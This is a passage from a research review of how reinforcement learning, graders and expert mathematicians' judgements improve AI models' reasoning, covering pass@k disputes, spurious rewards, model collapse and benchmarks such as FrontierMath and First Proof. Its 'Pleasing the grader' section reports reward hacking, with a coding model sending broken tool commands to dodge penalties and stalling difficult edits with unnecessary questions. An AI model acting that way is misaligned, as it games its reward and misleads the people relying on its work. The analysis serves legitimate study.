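Several teams have since produced counterexamples. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) cite ProRL, a study in which a model learned to solve letter puzzles that its base model handled poorly. For their own experiment, they adapted a video game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by their coloured tapes. They invented a new programming notation and new puzzles for it, so the model's earlier training data could not have contained the solutions.

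On one family of these puzzles, the starting model failed every test problem in all 128 attempts. Training with a pass-or-fail reward did not improve it, because no attempt passed. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case that a program handled correctly. Once the model produced an occasional full solution, they returned to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 more training steps, the model still succeeded less than 1% of the time. Then its success rate rose abruptly, and it eventually solved the whole family. In further tests, models trained this way did fairly well on harder versions of familiar tasks and on new combinations of skills, but poorly on tasks that needed a different kind of solution.

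The choice of problems also matters. In *h1* (2025), researchers joined school mathematics problems into increasingly long chains. After training on the chains, the model could solve problems it could not solve before, even when both versions had 128 attempts, while training on single problems did not produce this gain.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that partly supports both sides. The chance of completing a long argument is roughly the product of the chances of getting each step right. Suppose a proof has 40 steps and the model gets each right 80% of the time. It completes the proof about once in 7,500 attempts, so its pass@128 is under 2%. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model completes the proof in about 13% of attempts and its pass@128 is practically 100%, even though none of the steps is new to it.

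Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made the most progress on this dispute in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, because they tracked individual problems during training instead of comparing averages. The model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. It lost the ability to solve a larger number, so the average fell and hid the gains.

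They blame the losses on continued training on problems the model can already solve. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the estimated chance that at least one of 256 succeeds (pass@256) is already almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it makes the model's solutions less varied. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, the average one-attempt score on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

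Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and pass@256 on difficult tests rose above that of the base model. They gave each wrong attempt a reward of −1 without comparing it with the rest of its group, so the model could learn even from a group in which every attempt failed. A method that concentrates training on rarely solved problems raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of only three of the test's 30 problems. All of these experiments used models with about 7 billion weights and one set of training problems.

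Part of the disagreement comes from the measure. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time, so a problem that looks impossible may only be very hard. This doubt applies less to Sun and colleagues' result, where the model went from solving none of a whole family of puzzles to solving all of them.

Yue and colleagues' finding that ordinary training can narrow the range of problems a model can solve has held up well, but their stronger conclusion, that a trained model's abilities stay within those of its base model, has not. Training a model to exceed its base seems to require deliberate choices about problems and rewards. Developers who make only the usual choices may get better first answers but worse results over many attempts. Research mathematics is full of problems that models rarely solve, and *When RLVR Shrinks the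 Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts and a verifier are most useful on such problems.

### Gains from random rewards

A model's score can rise after training even when the rewards carry no information about whether its answers are correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500, a standard test of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Rewarding wrong answers also raised the score. Such rewards often did not improve models from two other families, Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

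Shao, Li and colleagues trace the gain from random rewards, whose effects might be expected to cancel out, to a safeguard that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 gets no credit for rising above 0.024, but a token at 0.90 would have to exceed 1.08 to lose credit, and no probability can exceed 1. The limit therefore holds back rare choices more than common ones, so training strengthens the model's existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math has a useful habit of writing its reasoning as computer code, without running it. The share of its answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90% under the meaningless rewards.

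Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5's training data included the MATH-500 test. When they gave the model the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Qwen's rate fell to zero on a test released after Qwen2.5.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised and repeated the training. Correct rewards brought steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and inverted rewards, given only for wrong answers, quickly ruined the model's arithmetic. They conclude that spurious rewards only help Qwen recall answers it has stored.

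This may not be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports gains from spurious rewards in models outside the Qwen family and attributes them to the models' strength. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, notes that the studies used different prompts and training settings, and describes the question as open.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested random rewards on copies of a model saved at different stages of its development. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so anything a model gains from them must come from what it already has. The earliest copies barely improved even with correct rewards. Later copies improved with correct rewards but not with random ones. Some runs with random rewards reached high accuracy, but only in a still later phase.

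An artificially low starting score can also create an apparent gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models and found discrepancies. Answer format is one likely cause. Chen and colleagues found that their base model scored better on every test once they accepted a correct answer in any box in the text, so some correct answers had previously been marked wrong because of their format.

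A claim that particular data improved a model's reasoning therefore needs several checks. *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing more than one family of models and comparing the results against a run with meaningless rewards. The test problems should be newer than the model, and the model should also be tested before the training, with a prompt and marking scheme that let it do its best. These checks can show that the training worked, but to show that mathematicians' problems or corrections made the difference, a developer would also have to train an identical model on the same amount of other material of similar difficulty.

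### Model collapse

If each model learns only from text written by the previous one, quality can decline from one generation to the next, which researchers call model collapse. Rare material is especially likely to be lost. If 1% of a model's proofs use an unusual technique, a random sample of 100 proofs will contain no examples of it about 37% of the time, and a model that learns only from that sample cannot recover the technique.

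The danger depends heavily on whether the older data is kept. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that errors kept growing when each generation's output replaced the earlier training data, but soon levelled off when new output was added to the original human data. AlphaProof's 10% share of human proofs follows a similar principle, though Hubert and colleagues do not report what happens without it.

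Filtering also helps. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a paper from Meta and New York University, tested this on matrix computation and news summarisation. Models collapsed on both tasks when trained on unfiltered output, but even imperfect verifiers could prevent it. This is encouraging for mathematics, where checking a proof is usually easier than finding one.

Training on filtered output can still make a model worse, however. In *Spend Wisely* (2025), models that trained on the same amount of filtered output in every round improved at first and then declined. Models that trained on more each round improved more steadily, although some of them also declined after very long training. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) reports that whether retraining helps depends partly on the verifier's own bias. A pass/fail filter also removes faulty proofs without preserving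 variety among the sound ones.

Some of the public argument is about what "model collapse" means. *Position* (2025) finds that researchers use the term for several different things, and that their predictions depend on how much human data they assume remains in use. The experiments give little reason to expect collapse at a company that checks its models' proofs and keeps its human data, though they do show why such a company would want a continuing supply of new problems.

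### Are solutions to open problems better training material?

Open research problems could be a useful source of training data because their solutions cannot have been in earlier training data, and some may contain methods that no textbook has, but there are few of these problems. Even the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 amount to less than one for every 100,000 statements on which AlphaProof trained.

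Most methods learn nothing from a problem until an attempt succeeds, so an unsolved problem uses computation without producing training material. This is presumably why AlphaProof's scheduler lowers the priority of problems the system repeatedly fails to solve.

Experiments support developers' usual preference for problems of medium difficulty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) compared training on problems of different difficulty, with the same number of attempts, and found that medium problems gave the best average results in all three settings tested. An occasional success on a very hard problem may not help much. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes problems that models fail to learn even though some of their attempts earn a reward.

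Checking results also takes time. An expert may need days to judge a solution written in ordinary prose. Lean is quicker, but someone has to check that the problem was translated into it correctly, because a mistranslation that was harmless in AlphaProof's practice problems would invalidate a claim to have solved an open problem.

Two results, however, favour training on material at the edge of a model's ability, which for the strongest models may by now include research problems. Chen and colleagues got their gains in pass@256 by training on problems that the model had just failed eight times, and Sun and colleagues used partial credit to make a family of seemingly impossible puzzles learnable. A single hard problem can also provide a lot of practice, as AlphaProof's variants do. But Hubert and colleagues created a specialist for the problems it was trying to solve and scored it on those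 same problems. They do not report whether it became better at mathematics in general.

No public experiment isolates the effect of training on solutions to open problems. Researchers would need to train at least two copies of one model with equal computing budgets, on training sets that differ only in whether the hard problems came from current research or from ordinary sources. They would then test both copies on unpublished problems. A large AI company could run this experiment privately, and may already have done so without publishing the result.

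## Does expert judgement improve models beyond what automatic checks can do?

Experts' verdicts can clearly make a model better at grading proofs, but the evidence is weaker that they make models better at writing proofs, planning research or generating ideas. Few studies compare expert judgement with the best automatic alternative, and several of those used other models to judge the results.

Checking only final answers can hide large differences between models' proofs. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), judges read the full solutions behind correct answers to contest problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar scores for final answers, but requiring a valid proof as well cut Gemini's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. A reward based only on final answers would have been about the same for both models.

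Lean does not have this weakness, but in 2025 general-purpose models were much better at writing proofs in ordinary prose. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost 83% of a sample of Putnam problems in prose, while the best open prover solved fewer than 19% in Lean. Formal systems have since closed much of the gap, and MerLean-Prover solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam. Experts' advantage over automatic checks is therefore shrinking in contest mathematics, but there is no equivalent of Lean for checking research plans.

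### Graded proofs

The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 contest problems. Thirteen judges, who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it, marked the proofs correct or incorrect and gave short reasons. Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those. That rate implies that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time, if their mistakes are unrelated.

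Dekoninck and colleagues used the verdicts to train a model with 8 billion weights as a grader, rewarding it when it agreed with the judges. On 292 proofs of problems outside the training set, its accuracy rose from 70.7% to 83.8%. Taking the majority of five gradings raised this to 88.1%, close to the 90.8% of OpenAI's GPT-5, the best grader they tested. Only 36% of the test proofs were correct, so a grader that rejected everything would have scored 64%, not much below the untrained model. This makes the gain from a few thousand verdicts more impressive. The gain was smaller on proofs from other sources.

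A good grader can improve a model's results without further training. When OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each problem and chose the best by comparing them in pairs, the share of correct proofs rose from 26% to 47%. But Dekoninck and colleagues did not use their trained grader to train a model that writes proofs.

Shao and colleagues did take that step with DeepSeekMath-V2, using the verifier they had trained on experts' grades. For the hardest problems they added a great deal of searching. The model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best of them for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematical experts then marked the highest-scoring proofs:

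| Contest | Result |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, part credit for another |
| Putnam 2024 | 118 of 120 points (best human score: 90) |

These results are good evidence that the whole system works, because people judged them. They don't show how much the experts' grades contributed, because the team reports no version trained without those grades. A separate comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, based on single attempts, is less informative because DeepSeek's own verifier graded the attempts, and the team had trained DeepSeekMath-V2 to score well with that verifier.

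DeepSeekMath-V2 earned part of its reward for assessing its own proofs accurately, and this training seems to have made it more candid about its failures. It typically identified the real faults in proofs it could not complete. By contrast, only 114 of more than 1,700 wrong solutions in the Open Proof Corpus included an admission that the model could not solve the problem, and all but five of those came from o3.

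### Research plans

Goel and colleagues trained a planning model using rubrics drawn from published papers, and a model graded the plans during training. Experts took part only at the end, when they blindly compared plans from the original model and the trained one. The team recruited 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, and assigned three to each of 100 research goals, with 45 minutes for each comparison.

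| Question | Judgements favouring the trained model |
|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the stated requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which investigation is sounder? | 72.5% |
| Which is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with fewer needless steps? | 36.4% |

Training made the plans more thorough but more complicated. The average overall mark rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, where 8 meant a student could mostly follow the plan with some further help. Nobody carried out the plans, so the answers about research outcomes are predictions.

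All three experts preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original's for two. Three people who each independently favoured the trained model 70% of the time would produce similar numbers, about 34 and three. The experts therefore shared a general preference for the trained model but agreed little about which goals it had handled better. One expert's verdict on one plan is a noisy training signal, so a developer would need many of them.

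Published papers may be a cheaper source of expert judgement. The experts rated 84% of the automatically extracted rubric items as necessary for a good plan, so models had drawn mostly sensible criteria from researchers' existing work without any expert grading a training example. For medical papers and recent preprints, Goel and colleagues relied on a jury of three models, whose scores showed relative improvements of 12% to 22%. By the same measure, training on medical papers also improved machine learning plans by 15%. This suggests the model learned general habits, such as being specific and checking for flaws, more than knowledge of any one field.

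### Reviews, citations and personal taste

In peer review, training on experts' work has produced only a small gain that people could notice. After Su and colleagues trained their reviewing model on 72,000 examples, human annotators preferred its reviews to human-written ones 85% of the time, up from 80% before training. They preferred reviews by GPT-5.2, which had none of this training, 90% of the time. All the reported percentages are multiples of five, which would fit 20 comparisons per system, and in that case the reviewing model's gain was one comparison. A companion model that answers reviewers improved more, from 70% to 80%, compared with 55% for GPT-5.2.

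The model improved more on behaviour that a program could check. Its score for citing only papers it had found in its searches rose from −0.82 to 0.86. Its scores for layout and for using the search tool reached or came close to their maximum within the first 100 training steps. Similarity to the human reviews improved more slowly and was still improving late in training.

Training on citations gave a stronger result, at least for predicting citations. Tong and colleagues tested whether their judge model could pick the more cited of two papers from the same field and period, counting a choice as correct only if the judge made it again when the order of the papers was reversed. Training raised the accuracy of a model with 30 billion weights from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. On mathematics papers, its accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.7%. The gains persisted for papers published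 after the training period and for pairs of papers linked to the same researcher, so the judge had learned more than which researchers attract citations. It also became better at predicting which of two conference submissions had received higher review scores, although it was trained only on citations.

Some of the largest gains are less meaningful. The smallest model went from 5.3% to 61.9%, but random choices would score about 25% under this scoring rule. The 5.3% suggests that the untrained model mostly chose options by their position, so part of what it learned was to stop doing that.

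Tong and colleagues then used a judge trained on citations to reward a model that proposes research ideas. Three other models, voting by majority, preferred its ideas to those of the original model 81.5% of the time. When the team repeated the training with the same judge before it had learned from citations, the resulting model still won 73.0% of the time. *Spurious Rewards* recommends a similar control that uses meaningless rewards. The comparison suggests that most of the improvement came from training against any reasonable judge, and that citations added 8.5 points. No person judged the ideas or tried them out.

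Personal taste is harder to get from a general-purpose model. Gu and colleagues tested how well their reward models could put pairs of ideas in the order that each of two doctoral researchers preferred:

| Source of the ratings used for training | Pairs ordered correctly, researcher 1 | Pairs ordered correctly, researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher's own | 76.6% | 80.0% |
| The other researcher's | 74.7% | 74.6% |
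| Language models' | 54–67% | 46–62% |

The two researchers' ratings were almost interchangeable, while the models' ratings were much less useful. The comparison is imperfect because the reward models trained on language models' ratings also received literature reviews. Still, it is some of the best evidence that people provide something a developer can't get just by asking another model.

It is unclear whether this produced better ideas. In blind comparisons with GPT-4.1, the researchers preferred ideas from the models trained to their taste in 19 of 30 pairs in one comparison and 17 of 30 in the other. Choosing at random would give at least 19 about 10% of the time and at least 17 about 29% of the time. GPT-4.1 was also an old model by the time of the test.

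### Learning from ordinary use

The studies so far use verdicts that people gave deliberately or published. A company with a popular product could also learn from what users do and say while working, but most conversations contain little usable criticism. For *WildReward* (2026), a reward model built from real chats, another model classified 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 86% of the messages that were neither positive nor negative were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

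Users' criticism does not always improve a model's answers. In an experiment from *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), a stronger model answered requests that had led to complaints, once without the complaint and once with it. A reward model gave the answer that used the complaint a higher score only 44% of the time, and only 9% of the time when the complaint was left out of the reward model's input. The answers were judged by a model, and the complaints came from WildChat, whose users are the general public. An expert's objection to a proof would probably be more useful.

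In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Meta's researchers trained on WildChat. They kept the users' messages, replaced the chatbot's answers with ones from Meta's own Llama model, and had the model rewrite unsatisfactory answers using the user's next message. They wanted to do the same for mathematics but found no open collection of real conversations about difficult reasoning, so they simulated the users. Their program took solutions in which human annotators had marked the wrong steps and generated comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". The improvements they report on reasoning tests show that pointing out where an error is can help, but they aren't evidence about mathematicians' chats because the feedback came from paid annotations.

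Programming tools provide evidence because programmers are skilled users who constantly accept or reject a model's work. Cursor, which makes a code editor, says it uses reinforcement learning on accepted and rejected suggestions to train Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company releases new versions to users throughout the day. According to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion.

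Cursor does something similar with Composer, which carries out larger programming tasks. According to a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev, Cursor produces a new version every five hours, based on billions of tokens from real use. Edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains are small, but whether an edit stays in the code is better evidence of quality than whether a programmer accepts it, since they may delete it a minute later.

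Skilled people can help to train the tools they use through ordinary use. It is uncertain whether this would work for research mathematics. A programmer gives a verdict in about a second, many times a day, whereas a mathematician may need days to judge one proof. Each comment from a mathematician could contain far more information, but a company would get far fewer comments and would have to work out which were right.

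### Pleasing the grader

Composer also learned to exploit its reward, a problem known as reward hacking. It sometimes sent broken commands to its tools because this avoided a negative score, and it put off difficult edits by asking unnecessary questions. Expert judgement becomes vulnerable to the same problem once a model judges in the expert's place.

Goel and colleagues observed this by having a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, grade plans from different stages of training. Up to about step 120, scores from both Claude and the grader used in training rose. After that, the training grader's scores kept rising, but Claude's no longer rose with them. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the weaker training grader to score them too highly. That grader also rated the plans as increasingly economical in cost and effort, while Claude rated them as less so.

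The team chose the version from step 100, before the scores diverged. The experts still preferred the original model's plans on feasibility, so at least one of the grader's blind spots had already affected the result. Grading a model with a copy of itself may make this worse. In the Open Proof Corpus, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 91.6% of o3's proofs correctly but only 79.4% of its own, and two of the other three models tested were also worst at judging their own proofs.

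Adding criteria can create conflicts between them. In *REM-CTX*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2026) rewarded a reviewing model for covering nine aspects of a good review, each scored separately. During training, the score for criticism tended to fall when the scores for praise, importance and discussion of results rose. A model rewarded for the total can therefore score higher by criticising less, although finding faults is a large part of a referee's job. The scoring also rewards a review for containing criticism whether or not the criticism is correct.

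General quality checks can limit the damage. When Gu and colleagues removed the penalties for poor scientific quality, the full system won 69 of 76 comparisons against the reduced one. Removing the reward for personal taste mattered less, as the full system then won 51 of 76. GPT-5.6 Terra judged these comparisons, and the reward was based on its own taste, so the figures may differ for a human researcher.

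Developers can trust a model grader more on some tasks than on others. The table includes kappa, which measures how much two graders agree. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Weighted kappa penalises large differences in marks more than small ones.

| Task | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers, with the right answer supplied | A cheap model and a stronger one | 97.6% |
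| Contest proofs marked right or wrong | GPT-5 and expert judges | 90.8% |
| | Two expert judges | 90.4% |
| Contest proofs marked from 0 to 7 | Two experts | Weighted kappa 0.76 |
| | Any of 20 models and the experts | Lower than 0.76 |
| Choosing the better research plan | A jury of three models and the experts' majority | Kappa 0.297 |

The figure for factual answers comes from *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In that study, training with rewards from the cheap model produced a much better research assistant than the usual method of counting words shared with the right answer. Experts would add little here, because the grader only has to recognise the same answer in different words.

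The marks from 0 to 7 come from *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, for which Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors worth a known number of points into correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts gave the same mark to 58% of the 48 resulting solutions and were within one point of each other on 85%. Deciding how much an error matters is evidently harder than deciding whether a proof is correct, for people as well as models.

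A better procedure can narrow this gap without new expert labels. Ospanov and colleagues had a model write a defence of each possible mark and then judge those defences repeatedly, giving more attention to the marks still in contention. This improved weighted kappa by 26.4% over the best earlier grading method and reduced grading error by 14%.

### How much expert data is needed?

Early in 2025, two projects suggested that a very small set of examples could be enough to improve a model's mathematical reasoning. s1 trained a model on 1,000 problems with worked reasoning, and LIMO used 817. Both models became much better at contest mathematics. The usual explanation was that the models already had the necessary knowledge and only had to learn to reason at length.

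However, these results provide little evidence about the effect of experts' verdicts. Both projects trained their models by imitation, and a Google model wrote the reasoning used in s1. Both also started from Qwen2.5 models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* later found that models in this family could complete standard test problems from memory.

Later work suggests that training a model to imitate a small set of examples helps only if the examples are very good. Goel and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion weights to imitate reference plans that another model had summarised from papers. The share of rubric items it satisfied, as judged by Claude 4 Sonnet, fell from 12.0% to 3.4%. The trained model copied the style of the reference plans, often down to the first word, but missed requirements stated in the goal. Reinforcement learning with rubrics, using a grader of the same size, raised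 the share to 21.7%.

Training a grader seems to take hundreds or thousands of verdicts when the starting model is already capable. The Open Proof Corpus has about 5,000, and Gu and colleagues' reward models learned each researcher's taste from 1,600 ratings. Thirteen people produced the corpus's verdicts in four weeks, which is well within the means of a university group, let alone a large AI company. More data can still help. Tong and colleagues found that accuracy rose by about the same amount each time they doubled their citation data, but a developer can collect citations in bulk without asking anyone for a judgement.

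### A lasting need or a starting stock?

Experts' labels increasingly seem to be a starting point for training models to grade contest proofs. DeepSeek's verifier began with them but relied on automatic grades by the end of its training. Ospanov and colleagues have also built a program that generates flawed proofs. It inserts errors worth a chosen number of points, then checks and revises the proof until the errors match the intended mark. Experts who checked 50 of these proofs gave marks within one point of the intended ones 83% of the time, and training on such proofs brought a model's grading closer to that of experts.

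Experts are still needed to notice the kinds of error that a verifier always misses. As those errors become subtler, a developer might need fewer labels in total but more from people who know the particular subject well.

None of these studies tested research mathematics, which is much harder. About 84% of the problems in the Open Proof Corpus are at high-school level and the rest are at undergraduate level. A grader that does well on them may not recognise a subtle gap in a specialised research argument. Even experts agreed only loosely about research plans, so a verifier has less of a common standard to learn.

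The companies with the strongest models will probably need experts the longest. Goel and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet to detect that their grader had become unreliable, which was possible because Claude was more capable than the model they were training. They point out that a developer training the most capable model would have no stronger model to use for this check and would have to ask human experts.

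## How do AI companies get experts to write problems and check results?

Companies can hire experts to produce training data, commission problems for a test, or publish a model's results and let other people find the mistakes. The table compares four cases. FrontierMath is a mathematics test that OpenAI paid for, while First Proof is one that mathematicians run themselves.

| Arrangement | What experts do | What they get | Who holds the result | Is training agreed? |
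|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid data work | Write problems, solutions and rubrics, or grade models' answers | Pay by the hour or task | Normally the company that pays | Yes, it is usually the purpose |
| FrontierMath | Write hard problems | For the hardest tier, $7,500 per problem that OpenAI's model failed | OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned | No, they are for evaluation |
| First Proof | Contribute unpublished problems and referee models' answers | Named credit for contributors; the organisers planned to pay referees | The organisers, who publish it after the test | No, but anyone can download it afterwards |
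| OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts | Read the papers and report errors | OpenAI has announced no payment for corrections | The corrected papers are public | OpenAI's announcement does not mention it |

### Paid data work

Data companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI recruit people with doctorates or professional experience and pay them to write problems, solutions and rubrics or to grade answers. The companies then pass this material to AI developers.

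Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, advertised tasks in the proof language Lean at £20–25 an hour. *A Mathematics AI Factory?*, a blog post from the time of Lean 3, an older version of the language, describes the advertisement. Before seeing it, the blogger had read about the business of producing training data and concluded that nobody would pay mathematicians to do it.

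By early 2025, recruiters were approaching people directly. In *Piecework jobs creating Lean 4 training corpora for LLMs*, Ericson (2025) told other Lean users that two organisations had offered him gig work writing examples to train a model to turn problems stated in English into Lean proofs. One offer came from Snorkel, a data company that grew out of Stanford's AI laboratory.

People who accept such work know they are being paid to produce training data, so disputes tend to be about employment. In 2024 and 2025, for example, contractors sued Scale AI and Surge AI, claiming that the companies should have treated them as employees. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* says that industry has offered mathematicians well-paid jobs, computing resources and interesting problems while universities are underfunded and academic posts are insecure. It also notes that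 many mathematicians did not expect their work to end up in systems whose uses they might find deeply troubling.

Agreeing to a task also means less if the expert doesn't know who the customer is, and this was the main complaint about FrontierMath.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures the progress of AI, built FrontierMath to test models on advanced mathematics. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives Epoch AI's side of the dispute. After a pilot funded by the investor Nat Friedman, Epoch AI approached several potential funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI may test any company's model on the problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

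Epoch AI could not name OpenAI publicly without its permission. It asked for that permission before announcing the test in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only later, ahead of announcing its o3 model. Epoch AI then disclosed the partnership, but did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions.

Many of the mathematicians did not know this when they handed over their problems. The contract had never prevented Epoch AI from telling them that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch AI accepts that it should have been more systematic and open with them. It has promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they start.

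OpenAI's access also affected how far others could trust its scores. Epoch AI's remedy was a holdout set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. If OpenAI's model did much better on the other 250 problems, this would suggest that the solutions had influenced it. However, a set of 50 can reveal only a large difference. If a model solves about half the problems and the two sets are equally hard, the gap would have to be roughly 15 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. This kind of holdout also keeps only the solutions secret, so a company could still have its own experts solve the questions or let a model practise on them.

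In its account, Epoch AI describes the problems as made for evaluation and does not discuss training. Tamay Besiroglu, one of its founders, wrote online in January 2025 that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. Outsiders can't easily check this, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. OpenAI could have benefited without training on the problems, for instance by using the scores to choose between versions of a model.

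OpenAI later commissioned harder problems. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports that Epoch AI collected a fourth tier, meant to challenge even academic mathematicians. A contributor earned $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve, and nothing for a problem it solved. Someone who spent 40 hours on a successful problem would have made nearly $190 an hour, far more than Prolific had offered.

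Progress was slow, so in May 2025 Epoch AI brought 30 mathematicians to Berkeley for a weekend. They worked in groups of six and eventually found ten questions the model could not answer. Ken Ono, a number theorist who helped lead the meeting, gave it what he considered a good doctoral-level problem, and it produced a solution in about ten minutes.

Contributors had to sign a nondisclosure agreement and discuss the problems only on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, because a language model might scan ordinary e-mail and learn from it. These rules protected the problems from accidental leaks but could not restrict what OpenAI did with the problems it received under contract.

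Paying experts did not guarantee correct problems either. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's AI-assisted check in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. After human review, Epoch AI revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. A developer using the original answers as rewards would have penalised some correct solutions.

Epoch AI now also sells a product that is closer to a training tool. Each problem in its *FrontierMath* collection of unsolved problems comes with a program that can check a proposed solution. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 668 rows filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Nobody knows whether one exists, but a program can check a candidate by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

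Anyone can buy access to these verifiers. The proceeds help expand the collection, and Epoch AI's main cost is paying the mathematicians who devise the problems and verifiers. The verifiers automatically score attempts at unsolved problems, as reinforcement learning requires, but this does not show that any buyer has used them for training. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that the organisation adds a solution to its main chart only after a mathematician confirms it, even if the verifier has already accepted it.

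### First Proof

The mathematicians who organised First Proof wanted a test that no AI company owned. One of them, Daniel Spielman of Yale, complained in Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* that AI company employees write almost all the papers about using language models for mathematics, so the papers look a bit like advertising.

For the first round of *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) shared ten unpublished questions from their own research. They uploaded the answers in encrypted form and released them on 13 February 2026, about a week after the questions. A model could not have learned the solutions from earlier training data. Everyone got each release at the same time, whereas OpenAI had privileged access to FrontierMath.

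OpenAI's model appeared to solve five of the ten problems and Google DeepMind's system six, for a combined total of up to eight different problems. The best publicly available models had solved only two in the organisers' own trials. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* lists several possible reasons for the gap, including better unreleased models and undisclosed help from people. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had chosen the best of a few attempts on some problems and that the process was not a properly controlled evaluation.

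The organisers had no funding or formal grading for that round. They relied on a message board where mathematicians discussed the solutions, and found some of the proofs nearly impossible to check. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, they then registered a nonprofit, the First Proof Foundation, and decided to run the models themselves and have human referees examine every answer. A company that wanted to enter an unreleased model had to let the organisers prompt it directly.

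*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) credits by name the 17 mathematicians who contributed its ten problems. The organisers planned to hire anonymous referees using grants and donations from AI companies, so the companies would help pay for the checking without choosing the problems or grading the answers.

Thirty mathematicians met at Harvard in June 2026 to grade the solutions. According to Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026), referees worked blind and rated each solution as essentially flawless, publishable after minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) reports that at least one of the four systems tested got a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. Martin Hairer, who helped set the first round, told Johnson that it takes a lot of effort to convince oneself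 that a model's proof is right, because models don't write in an honest way.

The organisers then published nearly everything. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists the problems, human and AI solutions, referee reports, execution logs, code and cost records among the available material. This makes the test unusually open and gives developers a small, high-quality set of expert judgements that they could use to train verifiers. The organisers controlled access until the test was over but gave up most of that control by publishing, so each new round needs new problems.

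### OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts

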